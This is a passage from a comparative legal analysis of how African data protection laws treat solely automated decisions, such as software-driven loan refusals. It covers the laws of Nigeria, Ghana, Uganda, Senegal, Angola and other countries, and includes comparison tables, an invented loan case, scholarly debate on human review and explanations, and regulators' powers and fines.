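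Nigerians also have a weaker claim to an explanation. Under section 34, a person can ask a controller whether it uses automated decision-making and how significant the consequences are for her. The section leaves out the GDPR's words on the logic involved. The EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet interpreted those words, so it offers a Nigerian applicant little help. She could argue instead that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, or rely on the general duty in section 24 to process data transparently.

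Section 3 of the Act exempts authorities that deal with crime, public health emergencies and national security from most of the obligations in Part V. The bar on automated decisions is in section 37, which is in Part VI, so as written it applies to the police and the security services. The drafters may not have meant this, and the regulator can exempt further kinds of processing by regulation. A security agency could also rely on a written law that authorises its automated decisions, provided that the law contains safeguards.

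The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Nigeria Data Protection Act-General Application and Implementation Directive* (GAID, 2025) contains more detailed rules. Its schedules include a standard notice for people with a grievance, which a refused applicant might use as a first step. The directive took effect on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission's General Application and Implementation Directive including cybersecurity regulation*.

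The GAID requires impact assessments for automated decisions with significant effects. According to *From principles to practice*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they are also mandatory for processing data for financial services through a digital platform. A digital lender that lets software decide loan applications therefore needs an assessment on both grounds.

Organisations that process personal data with AI must also set technical and organisational parameters for it. The law firm Omaplex's *Critical Assessment Of The Nigerian Data Protection Act–General Application And Implementation Directive* explains that these parameters must take account of the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and that the organisation files them with its compliance audit report. This gives the regulator some information about automated systems before anyone complains.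 But the filing only describes what the organisation plans or claims to do, and the regulator would have to inspect the system to learn whether employees really review its decisions.

### Mauritius and Tanzania

Mauritius's *Data Protection Act 2017* covers automated decisions in section 38, among the rights of individuals. *Mauritius Annex A*, a document from the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum, describes the section as a right not to be subject to such decisions, and Djeffal found the Mauritian rule aligned with Article 22. A separate part of the Act, on risky processing, has sections on impact assessments and on prior authorisation and consultation. The regulator may therefore see a risky system before the system makes any decisions.

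Tanzania's *Personal Data Protection Act* is a borderline case. Under section 36, a person may require a controller, through a procedure set by regulations, to ensure that no decision significantly affecting her rests solely on automatic processing. This part of the section is an *objection clause*, because it protects people only after they act. But the next subsection puts a duty on the controller whenever it makes such a decision, and the controller must perform that duty as soon as practicable, without waiting for a demand. A person can therefore benefit from this duty even if she has never heard of section 36.

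### The three main clauses compared

Of the clauses in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, only Kenya's requires written notice after every significant decision that software makes alone. South Africa's is the only one that allows no exception for consent, but also the only one that does not expressly provide for human review.

| | South Africa, section 71 | Kenya, section 35 and regulation 22 | Nigeria, section 37 |
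|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Solely automated decision with legal consequences or a substantial effect, based on processing intended to provide a profile | Solely automated decision with legal effects or a significant effect | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| **Exceptions** | Connected with a contract, if the person gets what she asked for or has safeguards; law or code of conduct with safeguards | Necessary for a contract; law with safeguards; consent | Necessary for a contract; written law with safeguards; consent |
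| **Notice of the decision** | No express duty | In writing, as soon as reasonably practicable | No duty in section 37 |
| **Human review** | Not expressly required; the contract exception may require a chance to make representations | New decision not based solely on automated processing, on request; human intervention | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| **Explanation** | Enough about the logic to make representations, where a refusal relies on the contract exception | Logic, significance and likely consequences | Significance and likely consequences, on request under section 34; no mention of logic |
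| **Exempted public bodies** | Cabinet, provincial executive councils and courts' judicial functions; security and crime-fighting work where other laws have adequate safeguards | National security organs; other bodies where national security or the public interest makes the processing necessary; some civil registration bodies, from regulation 22 only | None from section 37 on the text of section 3, but the regulator can exempt kinds of processing |

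## Clauses that require an objection, and the French and Portuguese models

In Ghana and Uganda, software may make a decision about a person unless she has told the controller in writing that it may not. Both parliaments took this objection clause from Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, but their versions cover far fewer decisions. Senegal and Morocco followed French law instead, and Angola followed Portugal's. In those three countries, the person does not have to send a notice first, though she may still have to do most of the work to get a different result.

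### The steps in Ghana and Uganda

Section 41 of Ghana's *Data Protection Act, 2012* and section 27 of Uganda's *Data Protection and Privacy Act* (2019) are nearly identical. Both concern decisions that "significantly" affect someone and rest solely on automatic processing of her personal data. Neither section requires the decision to have a legal effect or the software to profile her.

Suppose a charity in Kampala lets software choose which applicants receive emergency cash, and the software turns a woman down. Under the Ugandan clause:

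1. She could have written to the charity beforehand, requiring it not to make significant decisions about her by software alone.
2. If she sent no such notice, the charity may let the software decide, but it must tell her "as soon as reasonably practicable" that it did so.
3. She then has 21 days to demand in writing that the charity reconsider.
4. The charity has 21 days from receiving her demand to tell her in writing what steps it has taken.
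5. If the answer does not satisfy her, she has 14 days to complain in writing to the National Information Technology Authority, which houses Uganda's data protection office.
6. If the Authority finds that the charity has failed to comply, it must order the charity to do so within seven days.

If the charity notifies her on 1 March and everyone uses the full time allowed, her complaint reaches the Authority on 26 April. Section 27 sets no time limit for the Authority to reach its finding, and emergency cash may be of little use by the time it does.

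Ghana's clause has the same two 21-day periods but is looser in other respects. The controller only has to say what steps it *intends* to take. The section sets no deadline for complaining to the regulator, the Data Protection Commission, which may, but need not, order the controller to comply.

The wording leaves some doubt about who has the first 21 days. Both Acts attach the words "within twenty-one days after receipt of the notification" to the demand for reconsideration, which could mean that the controller must finish reconsidering within that time. CIPIT's *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda* treats the period as the person's deadline for making the demand. This reading is probably right, because the British Act worked that way and the next subsection gives the controller a separate 21 days.

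Short summaries of the law can omit that a person has to act. Data Protection Africa, a website with factsheets on national laws, lists a right not to be subject to automated decisions among the rights of people in Ghana. But under section 41, a person has to send a notice before she can enforce that right against a controller.

### What the controller must do when it reconsiders

The Ghanaian and Ugandan clauses let a person demand only that the controller reconsider its decision, whereas the British and Kenyan Acts also let a person demand a new decision made some other way. Neither clause requires an employee to take part, so the charity could run the same software again. The clauses also do not require the charity to accept new information from her or give reasons for the second decision.

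She could try to close this gap by sending both notices at once. The advance notice covers "any decision" that significantly affects her, which should include the one the charity makes when it reconsiders. If so, the charity could not leave that decision to software alone. The wording seems to support this argument, but few applicants are likely to think of it without a lawyer.

### Loans and most other decisions are exempt

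The example above involves a charity because a lender would be exempt. Neither clause applies to a decision made while considering whether to enter into a contract with the person, with a view to entering into one, or in the course of performing one. This exemption clearly covers a lender's refusal of a loan and an employer's rejection of a job application. It also covers an insurer's decision on a claim under an existing policy, because that decision is part of performing a contract.

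The British Act also had a contract exemption, but it applied only if a further condition was met, such as the controller having taken steps to protect the person's interests. Ghana and Uganda dropped that condition. A lender in Accra can therefore use software to refuse an applicant without telling her, hearing her or reconsidering, and still comply with section 41. Giving the lender notice in advance would not help her, because none of the section applies to exempt decisions.

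Decisions made for a purpose that legislation authorises or requires are also exempt. Unlike in Kenya and Nigeria, the legislation does not have to mention software or contain safeguards. If a statute requires an agency to pay benefits to poor households, the agency can argue that choosing those households by computer serves an authorised purpose. Ghana's minister can add exemptions by regulation.

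The clauses cover only decisions that involve neither a contract nor a statutory purpose, such as a private foundation's choice of scholarship students or the charity's choice of families. These decisions can matter a great deal to the people concerned, but they don't include most of the credit, hiring and public benefit decisions for which automated-decision clauses seem most useful. Ghana may replace its Act, but the *Data Protection Bill, 2025* keeps a clause under the same heading.

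### People who never learn that software decided

Where the clauses do apply, a person's chance to use them depends heavily on the controller's notice. If the charity does not notify the woman, the 21 days for demanding reconsideration never start. Her right therefore does not expire, but she has no reason to use it if she assumes that an employee turned her down.

The charity may face no consequences for staying silent. Both clauses provide for an order only after the person concerned complains. Uganda's data protection office also has a general power to monitor and investigate, so it could look for missing notices itself. But failing to send a notice is not an offence under the Ugandan Act, whose offences cover matters such as unlawfully disclosing or selling personal data. A person who suffers damage or distress can claim compensation under either Act, but she would first have to discover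 the breach, and the controller has a defence if it took reasonable care.

A Ghanaian who suspects that software refused her can also ask for an explanation under section 35. If she identifies herself, the controller must explain within 40 days the "logic or rationale" of a decision that significantly affects her and was based solely on automated processing. Section 35 has no exemption for contracts, so it covers the loan refusals that section 41 leaves out. An applicant could learn that the lender counted a repaid debt as unpaid and ask for a correction, though she cannot demand a new decision.

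The duty to explain does not apply where the data are a trade secret. Credit-scoring companies are likely to rely on this exception, as SCHUFA did in Germany. EU law now provides for a regulator or court to weigh both sides' interests, but Ghana's Act does not. The Commission can order a controller to answer a request, so it might examine a doubtful claim of secrecy, but only if the applicant takes the matter to the Commission.

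Uganda has no equivalent duty. Its section 24 lets a person find out what data a controller holds about her and who has had access to them, but not how the controller reached a decision. Section 9 protects borrowers more, because it bars the processing of financial information unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to lenders covers information given freely and with the person's consent. A lender that scores applicants on financial records taken from their phones without permission therefore breaches section 9, even though its refusals are exempt from section 27. However, an applicant who consented cannot use section 9 to challenge her score.

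### Senegal and the French model

Senegal's 2008 law protects people without requiring a notice from them. Article 48 has separate rules for courts and for everyone else.

A court may not base a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on any automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial could not base the decision on software that scores how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The rule omits the word "sole", as did the French law of 1978, so the judge might not be allowed to use the score even as an aid. A more lenient reading is possible, since a score that the judge consults but gives little weight may not be the "basis" of the decision. The rule does not cover software that does not evaluate personality, such as a program that calculates interest on a debt.

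Article 48 bars all other decisions only if they have legal effects and rest *solely* on automated processing meant to define a person's profile or evaluate aspects of her personality. A bank officer in Dakar may therefore consult a credit score before making her own decision, but a judge may not use a behavioural score in this way.

The general rule covers only decisions with legal effects, while the laws of Ghana, Uganda and Kenya also cover decisions that significantly affect a person in other ways. A Senegalese lender could argue that Article 48 does not apply to refusing a loan, because a refusal does not change the applicant's legal position. That argument would be much weaker if the lender's software cancelled an existing loan agreement.

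Even if a refusal does count, the lender has another way to comply. Under Article 48, a decision connected with making or performing a contract does not count as solely automated if the person had an opportunity to present her observations. The same is true of a decision that gives her what she asked for. A lender can therefore let software decide, provided that refused applicants can respond. The article does not require anyone to read their responses. Unlike South Africa's contract exception, it also does not require the lender to explain the software's logic.

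Article 48 gives firmer protection against public bodies, because it makes no exception for consent or for decisions that another law authorises. Senegal keeps a register of poor households, the Registre National Unique, and the country's regulator advised on its redesign in the third quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Données personnelles au pays* (2026). If an agency used such a register to cut off a family's benefit solely because of a computed poverty score, the family would have a good argument that the decision had a legal effect and rested on a profile. The family's consent would not be a defence, and the passage on contracts would probably not help the agency either, although a later statute could still authorise the practice.

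However, the family would have to find out that software made the decision, because Article 48 does not require anyone to disclose it. The regulator dealt with 13 complaints between July and September 2026, and allAfrica says they concerned scams, phishing, data breaches and unsolicited marketing. Nothing in that list suggests that people use Article 48, though one quarter is too short to show that nobody does. Cherry's *Legal updates surrounding Senegal's New Deal Technologique (NDT) Horizon 2034* reports that the 2008 law remains in force while the government works on a replacement, which it unveiled in draft in January 2026.

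Benin and Côte d'Ivoire belong to ECOWAS, whose 2010 Act contains the same pair of rules in Article 35. Côte d'Ivoire passed a data protection law in 2013, and Benin included data protection in a broader digital code in 2018. The Act binds the states themselves, so a refused applicant would normally rely on the national text. A judge in either country who found that text unclear would have good reason to interpret it in line with Article 35.

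### Angola and the Portuguese model

Portugal's 1998 law, which implemented the 1995 Directive, let the regulator authorise automated decisions and set the safeguards. Article 29 of Angola's 2011 law follows this model. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on an automated evaluation of her, for example of her creditworthiness. It makes exceptions for contracts, on much the same terms as the Directive, and for decisions that the regulator authorises.

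For more than eight years, Angola had nobody in office to give that authorisation. A presidential decree created the regulator, the Agência de Protecção de Dados, in October 2016, and its leaders took office in October 2019, according to DLA Piper Africa's *Personal Data in Angola*. Until then, a controller that wanted to make automated decisions lawfully had to rely on the contract exception. In theory, the delay should have made the law stricter, but it also left people without a data protection regulator to complain to if a controller ignored Article 29.

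It is unclear whether Angolans must invoke Article 29 to be protected by it. The law firm CMS calls it a "right to non-automated individual decisions" and lists it with access and objection among the rights that people may exercise, which suggests that the person must act. But the EU's Court of Justice treated similar words in the GDPR's Article 22 as a prohibition, and an Angolan court could do the same. Article 29 sets out no notice procedure like Ghana's, which makes it easier to argue that the article is a prohibition.

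A person who wants to enforce the right will have to act in any case. CMS reports that the regulator advises people affected by a data breach to contact the controller first, and then to file a complaint that identifies the alleged offender and includes documents or other evidence. If the regulator expects the same in a dispute over an automated decision, that person will struggle to provide evidence, because the best proof that software decided alone is in the controller's own files.

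### Morocco has a clause and Tunisia does not

Article 11 of Morocco's 2009 data protection law closely follows the French model. It shares with Senegal's law the stricter rule for courts, the general rule limited to legal effects and the passage on contracts. A lender in Casablanca, like one in Dakar, can therefore argue that refusing a loan has no legal effect, or point out that the borrower had a chance to respond.

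Tunisia's 2004 law has no automated-decision clause, as Djeffal found, and the version of Convention 108 now in force does not supply one. A Tunisian denied a loan by automated decision still has general data protection rights, such as seeing her data and having mistakes corrected, but she cannot use the law to insist that a human take part in the decision.

A Tunisian borrower is hardly worse off than a Ugandan one, because Uganda's automated-decision clause excludes loans. A count of African countries with such a clause would include Uganda but not Tunisia, which would overstate the difference between them for borrowers.

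The table shows what each law requires of the individual, and what is left for someone whose loan application software has refused.

| Law | What the person must do for the protection to apply | Must the controller say that software decided? | Position of a refused loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ghana**, section 41 | Send a written notice in advance, or demand reconsideration within 21 days of the controller's notification | Yes, unless the decision is exempt | Exempt from section 41; can ask for the logic under section 35, except for trade secrets |
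| **Uganda**, section 27 | The same as in Ghana, then complain within 14 days if the controller's answer does not satisfy her | Yes, unless the decision is exempt | Exempt from section 27; section 9 limits the use of her financial information |
| **Senegal**, Article 48 | Nothing in advance; use any chance to present observations on a contract decision | No duty in Article 48 | Protected only if a refusal has a legal effect and she had no chance to present observations |
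| **Benin and Côte d'Ivoire**, through Article 35 of the ECOWAS Act | Nothing in advance, but she would normally rely on national law | Not part of the two rules | Protected by the general rule only if a refusal has a legal effect |
| **Angola**, Article 29 | Unclear whether she must invoke the right; no notice procedure | No duty in Article 29 | Covered, but the lender can use the contract exception if it has safeguards |
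| **Morocco**, Article 11 | The same as in Senegal | No duty in Article 11 | The same as in Senegal |
| **Tunisia**, 2004 law | No clause to invoke | No | General rights only, such as access and correction |

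## How scholars read the clauses, tested on one refused loan

Legal scholars disagree about what automated-decision clauses mean, and their arguments are easier to judge when applied to the same case. The case below is invented.

A market trader uses an app to ask a digital lender for a loan worth $80. A second company turns data from her phone and her mobile-money account into a score of 412, below the lender's cut-off of 450. An employee sees her name, the score and the cut-off on a screen and clicks "confirm". He confirms 600 refusals a day, at about four seconds each, and has never reversed one. The trader learns by text message that she is not eligible.

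She does not know how she lost points. The scoring model took off 45 points because a debt she repaid last year still appears as unpaid. She has poor sight and uses a screen reader, software that reads a phone's display aloud. The model took off another 20 points for phone habits common among screen-reader users. To open the app, she had to tick a box agreeing to automated scoring.

Suppose this happens in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana. Scholars can show which readings fit each law's wording and what they would mean for the trader, but they cannot show how a regulator or judge will rule. Genga (2025), in *A review of the adequacy of Kenya's and South Africa's data protection*, wrote that no court had yet tested the Kenyan or South African clause. For Nigeria and Ghana, the answers rest mainly on the wording of the statutes.

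### Is an $80 loan important enough?

All four laws cover only decisions with serious effects, and the lender may say that $80 is too little to matter. Under POPIA, South Africa's data protection act, the decision must affect a person "to a substantial degree". Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, found no South African judgment on that phrase. Novazi asks whether the effect should be judged from the person's own point of view or by an outside standard, and argues that decisions on access to finance should qualify. If $80 buys the trader's stock for the week, she has a good argument by either standard.

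In *The regulation of automated decision making and profiling*, a 2024 book chapter comparing South African and EU law, Alkalay recommends that South Africa's regulator also consider the combined effect of decisions that look insignificant individually. That would help the trader if, say, five lenders bought scores from the same company, because a score of 412 might then shut her out of all five.

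### A ban or a right to object?

The trader did not object before the refusal. If the clause is a ban, the lender broke the law when its software turned her down, unless an exception applied. A regulator that can investigate on its own initiative could look into all 600 of that day's refusals. If the clause is only a right to object, the lender cannot breach it until she objects, and then only in her case.

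Ghana's clause is a right to object, but it exempts loan decisions, so objecting would not help the applicant. Kenya and Nigeria give people a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, a phrase the EU's Court of Justice read as a prohibition in the GDPR. Alkalay argues for the same reading of the GDPR, partly because it has a separate right to object, in Article 21, where its drafters would have put automated decisions if they had wanted people to object to them. That argument also works for Kenya's Act, which has a separate right to object in section 36.

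South Africa's clause has caused more disagreement, even though its wording is the plainest. Alkalay calls it "clearly prohibitive" and thinks it needs no further analysis. Burger-Smidt (2019), in the law firm article *When machines make decisions*, wrote that "in theory it provides for an objection". Novazi thinks the wording supports both readings, but finds the ambiguity in the phrase "shall have the right not to be subject to", which is not in section 71. That section says a person "may not be subject to" the decision. Section 5 of the Act, a general list of rights, is closer to the phrase Novazi quotes, but it refers back to section 71 for the details, so Alkalay has the better argument on the text.

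Novazi prefers the ban anyway, for practical reasons that apply in any country. Under a ban, a lender must make sure it meets an exception before it lets software decide. Under a right to object, unlawful decisions continue until someone challenges them, and people cannot challenge a process they do not know about. Novazi suggests a "blended approach", in which the law allows automated decisions only in defined circumstances and also lets people contest them. South Africa's contract exception already comes close, because it can require the lender to let a refused applicant make representations.

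### Does the employee's click count?

If the employee's four seconds count as human involvement, the decision was not solely automated, and the trader loses whatever protection the clause gave her. Novazi calls this a loophole and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for a process that stays automated in substance while a person at the end makes it look supervised.

A common test comes from guidelines that EU regulators adopted under the GDPR. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. The employee may well have the authority, but his screen shows only two numbers and four seconds is too short to look anything up, so on this test the refusal was solely automated.

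Kenya's regulator applies much the same test, although the definition in Kenya's General Regulations covers only decisions made without any human involvement. CIPIT's *Automated Decision-Making Policies in Africa* (2023) found that the laws of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa do not clearly define automated decision-making, so judges could adopt either reading.

Novazi wants South Africa's legislature to amend section 71 to define meaningful human oversight. The trader could win without an amendment, because the test in section 71 is what the decision is *based* on, not whether a person was involved. If an employee adds no information or judgement, the decision is still based on the score alone. The same argument is available under the other three laws, which use similar words. A lender's lawyer would reply that legislators who wanted to cover nominal review could have said so.

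Genga would avoid the problem by requiring transparency and an explanation whenever software plays a part in a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Kenya's law and Article 22 of the GDPR both use the word "solely", but Genga mistakenly contrasts the two, giving the GDPR's word as "largely".

Even if the click does count, the trader keeps her other rights. Alkalay distinguishes the rules for solely automated decisions from the general duties that apply to every use of personal information, such as keeping it accurate and correcting mistakes. The general duties may help her more in this case, because she can demand that the lender or the scoring company correct the record of her debt, whoever made the decision. According to guidance from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, a person whose score rests on inaccurate data can have the score itself reviewed and corrected.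 Hers would rise to 457, above the cut-off, but she would first have to find out that the debt was the problem.

### Would better human review help?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that the lender would make better decisions if it gave its employee ten minutes for each application.

Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents, most of them about governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green then compared the role these policies gave reviewers with research on how people use algorithms' advice. In most of that research, people were bad at telling good outputs from bad ones. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. When American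 judges departed from the recommendations of risk-scoring software, they often did so to detain defendants it had recommended for release.

Green concludes that a rule requiring human review can do harm, because it gives a false sense of security and lets organisations blame junior staff for the software's mistakes. Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

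This evidence is several years old, and none of the examples comes from African lending. The findings also differ, since child-welfare staff in one American county overrode many of their software's errors. More recent legal writing still relies on this evidence. Novazi cites Green's work for the point that reviewers may lack the expertise, time or incentive to disagree with software.

One reply is that the law can define meaningful review. The policies in Green's survey already suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on its recommendation. Novazi's proposed definition adds accountability for the result. Under Kenya's guidance, someone with authority to reverse or modify an automated decision must consider any challenge to it. An inspector could check much of this from the lender's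 records of how long the employee spends on each case, what his screen shows and how many refusals he reverses.

Green anticipates this reply and answers that the three elements either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve. A definition of meaningful review would still help the trader, because it would stop the lender from escaping the clause with a four-second click, but it would not make the reviewer any better at judging whether she will repay. Her case may be easier than the ones Green describes, though. An employee who asked her about the debt could look at proof of payment, and checking a fact takes less skill than evaluating a prediction.

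### Who made the decision?

The lender can say it did not calculate the score, and the scoring company can say it did not refuse the loan. The EU's SCHUFA ruling deals with this by treating a score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, as a lender that refuses everyone below 450 clearly does.

It is less certain that South Africa's clause covers the scoring company. Some South African commentators treat profiling and automated decision-making as the same thing, and Burns and Burger-Smidt wrote in a 2018 commentary that section 71 prohibits creating a profile automatically. Alkalay argues that they are mistaken, because profiling someone and making a decision about her are separate steps. On this reading, section 71 applies only to what the lender does with the score of 412, not to how the scoring company produces it.

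A South African court could still follow SCHUFA and treat the score itself as a decision. If it doesn't, the trader might have no claim under section 71 against either company, because the lender could argue that its employee made the decision, and the scoring company could argue that it only supplied a number.

Section 35 of Kenya's Act also binds processors, so the scoring company cannot avoid it just by saying that it worked for the lender. But the trader would still have to show that the company took a decision. SCHUFA is likely to be most persuasive in Nigeria, whose clause is the closest of the four to Article 22. In Ghana, whether the company took a decision matters mainly for explanations, since a lender that bought the score may be unable to explain it.

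### Does a contract or her consent excuse the refusal?

Kenya and Nigeria allow a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. The lender could argue that automation is necessary because it cannot afford real human review of such small loans. Reviewing 600 refusals a day at ten minutes each would take 100 hours, or about thirteen full-time employees. The trader could answer that few refused applicants would ask for a review, and that the lender would only need to review those cases.

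The necessity defence is also hard to reconcile with the lender's argument about the click. The lender would have to argue that software must decide these applications alone, while also arguing that the clause doesn't apply because a person already decides them. It may put both arguments to a regulator as alternatives, but evidence for one tends to weaken the other.

Even if the contract justifies the decision, it does not justify every use of data behind it. The Kenyan guidance gives the example of a digital lender that collects contact lists and social media activity for credit scoring. The regulator treats this as a violation because the lender does not need such data to assess creditworthiness. If the trader's score drew on her contacts, she would have a separate complaint.

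The consent box she had to tick is unlikely to help the lender in Kenya. It might help in Nigeria, where the rules on consent are looser, but she could still demand human intervention and contest the refusal.

In South Africa the lender does not have to show that the automated decision was necessary, but it must take appropriate measures to protect an applicant who does not get what she asked for. A text message telling her that she is not eligible gives her neither a chance to respond nor any information about the software's logic. The lender would therefore not qualify for the contract exception, and the refusal would be unlawful unless a law or code of conduct covered its decisions.

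Consent would not exempt the refusal from section 71 of South Africa's Act. Novazi at one point lists explicit consent among the section's exceptions, but the section does not include it. However, Alkalay points out that under section 18 a person can agree not to be notified when a company collects her information. If the app's terms included such a waiver, the trader might never hear of the scoring company.

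In Ghana the lender needs no excuse, because the clause exempts the refusal altogether.

### What explanation does the lender owe her?

Scholars have argued over whether the GDPR gives people a right to have a particular decision explained or only a general description of the system. Novazi sorts explanations by when the person receives them and what they cover. Applied to the trader, they might look like this:

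- **A general explanation before the decision:** "We score applicants on phone and mobile-money data and refuse anyone below 450."
- **A general explanation after it:** "Your score was too low. Past repayments count for more than anything else in our model."
- **A specific explanation after it:** "An unpaid debt cost you 45 points. Without it, your score would have been 457."

Only the specific explanation tells her what to correct.

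Novazi and Alkalay disagree about whether South Africa's Act entitles her to an explanation. Novazi writes that the Act does not explicitly grant this right, so it has to be inferred, either from section 71 together with the Act's general rules on openness and accuracy, or from the duty to give people enough information about the logic of the processing to make representations. Novazi recommends that the legislature add an express right. Alkalay thinks the duty to give this information already amounts to an "undeniable right to explanation" and praises it as better than anything in the GDPR.

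Alkalay is probably closer to right about what the duty requires, because the trader cannot make useful representations about a debt if nobody tells her that it counted against her. But the duty is part of the safeguards for the contract exception, so it is not the free-standing right that Novazi wants. Chivizhe (2026), in *Automated decision making in financial services*, also finds that South Africa's standards for explanations and human intervention are not specific enough, and calls for a banking code of conduct.

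Genga considers South Africa's law more progressive than Kenya's here, because Kenya's Act requires notice of an automated decision but no account of its logic. Genga describes the Act correctly but does not discuss Kenya's General Regulations, which do require such an account.

Genga also reads the exceptions in both Acts as releasing organisations from their duties to inform people. On that reading, a Kenyan lender would have to notify people only of decisions that the Act forbids anyway. It makes more sense to read the exceptions as lifting the ban but leaving the duty to notify in place. In South Africa, giving the information is one of the conditions for using the contract exception.

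| Country | What the trader could obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Kenya** | Written notice that software decided, and the logic and consequences; the regulator's guidance adds a "meaningful explanation" on request | If the click counts as human involvement, the General Regulations' duty to explain does not apply |
| **Nigeria** | On request, whether software decided and how significant the consequences are | She would have to argue that she cannot contest a refusal without knowing the reasons |
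| **South Africa** | Enough about the logic to respond to the refusal | The lender owes this only if it relies on the contract exception, and it has no express duty to tell her that software decided |
| **Ghana** | On request, the "logic or rationale" of the decision | The lender can refuse if the data are a trade secret |

Section 32 of South Africa's Constitution offers another possible route. Novazi notes that it gives everyone access to information held by another person if they need it to exercise or protect a right. The trader could try using it to get information from the scoring company, though a statute on access to information allows refusals on several grounds.

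The trader is unlikely to learn everything about the model. Alkalay argues that South Africa's Act does not protect de-identified data or profiles of groups. On that reading, she might obtain the data held about her, but not the patterns the company found among other borrowers. Kenya's regulator counts scores and other inferences about an identifiable person as personal data, so in Kenya she could at least ask to see her score of 412.

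### Could she show disability discrimination?

Even the specific explanation would leave out the 20 points the trader lost for her phone habits. Restoring them would raise her score only to 432, still below the cut-off. The lender could truthfully tell her that the debt made the difference, and she would never learn that she had also lost points for habits linked to her disability.

This is what Genga calls proxy discrimination, in which software uses a neutral-looking fact closely linked to a protected characteristic. Genga argues that data protection law can reduce discrimination by restricting access to information about disability, because people cannot act on information they do not have. But Genga also wants the law to let companies use this information to test their software for bias.

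The trader's case supports the second proposal more than the first. The scoring company never asked about her sight, so a rule against collecting disability data might not have prevented the penalty. The company would also struggle to discover the problem without knowing which applicants have poor sight.

Neither Act deals with this clearly. Genga notes that Kenya's list of sensitive data does not include disability. It does include health data, but the definition of health data may not cover information from assistive technology such as a screen reader. Genga thinks section 45 of Kenya's Act might allow companies to use sensitive data to test for bias, though not expressly.

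Genga argues that South Africa's Act gives disability only ordinary protection because disability appears in its general definition of personal information. This argument is weak because the same definition lists health, which the Act still protects as special information. The trader could argue that information about her sight is information about her health.

Her most direct claim would be in Kenya, under regulation 22's rule against discriminatory effects. She would still need evidence from many applicants, because her refusal alone cannot show that the model treats screen-reader users worse than others. Genga found no such case in Kenya or South Africa and turned to the United States for examples. Derek Mobley, a job applicant there, claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability, and in July 2024 a US court refused to dismiss his claim. He argued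 that the software could infer these characteristics from other information, including personality test results.

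## Regulators' powers, money and staff

If the refused trader complained to a regulator, the outcome would depend on what the clause means and on whether the regulator had the legal power to act against the lender, money to investigate, and staff who could work out how the lender had reached its decision. Some countries with a data protection law have no working regulator.

### What twenty laws allow

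For the 2025 study by Raji and colleagues, three researchers separately read the English versions of 20 countries' laws that were online in March 2024. For each item on a fixed list, such as a power to impose sanctions, they recorded "Yes" or "Not mentioned".

At first they often disagreed, scoring 0.35 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They then showed each other the sections they had relied on, decided to count only explicit provisions, and coded the laws again. The score rose to 0.77, although by then the three had heard each other's arguments. Some disputes remained. For example, Zimbabwe's regulator has to ask a court to act against a controller, and two of the three did not count that as an administrative sanction, meaning a penalty or order that the regulator imposes itself.

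| Provision | Countries, out of 20 | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | 20 | Four are part of an existing agency, by the study's count |
| Registration by controllers | 20 | Malawi, Nigeria and Somalia require it only from the more important ones |
| Criminal penalties | 20 | In Mauritius, the director of public prosecutions must agree to a prosecution |
| Administrative sanctions | 17 (85%) | Unclear in Lesotho, Uganda and Zimbabwe |
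| Private lawsuit for compensation | 13 (65%) | Unclear in Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia |
| Compliance audits | 10 (50%) | Unclear in South Africa |

A few of these figures are doubtful. The article counts four regulators inside other agencies, those of Rwanda, Eswatini, Zimbabwe and Malawi. There are at least six, because Uganda's office is part of the National Information Technology Authority and Côte d'Ivoire's regulator is its telecommunications authority. The article is also inconsistent on São Tomé and Príncipe, which it includes among the countries that allow lawsuits and later among those whose laws do not mention damages. It treats Uganda as unclear, although the Ugandan Act lets people claim compensation for damage or distress.

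Audits matter for automated decisions because they can uncover a system that nobody has complained about. The researchers found no explicit provision for audits in nine of the laws, including those of Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania. They also found no provision for class actions in any of the 20 laws, though they did not check each country's rules of court procedure. If those rules do not allow them either, the lender's 600 refused applicants would have to sue one by one.

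Coding statutes in this way cannot show whether a regulator uses its powers, and this study did not code clauses on automated decisions. It also left out regulations, including the Kenyan rule that requires a controller to explain its software's logic. Its language requirement excluded Senegal, Morocco and Angola. It records a "Yes" for fines however small or large the fine the law allows.

### The largest possible fines

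Section 63 of Kenya's Act limits a fine to 5 million shillings or, for a business, 1% of its turnover in the previous year, "whichever is lower". The maximum is therefore 5 million shillings for any business with a turnover of 500 million or more. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion shillings, that is 0.01% of turnover.

Nigeria's Act instead sets the maximum fine for a controller "of major importance" at ₦10 million or 2% of its annual gross revenue, whichever is greater, so a controller with revenue of ₦50 billion could be fined up to ₦1 billion. For other controllers, Juma and Faturoti give a figure of ₦2 million. South Africa's Act limits administrative fines to R10 million, regardless of the size of the responsible party.

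The difference is larger than the amounts in local currency suggest. At rough 2025 exchange rates (130 shillings, 1,500 naira and 18 rand to the dollar), the Kenyan company in this example is more than ten times as large as the Nigerian one, yet its maximum fine is about one-seventeenth of the Nigerian company's. The table applies the same exchange rates to three imaginary companies.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine in Kenya | In Nigeria, if of major importance | In South Africa |
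|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $6,700 | $556,000 |
| $10 million | $38,500 | $200,000 | $556,000 |
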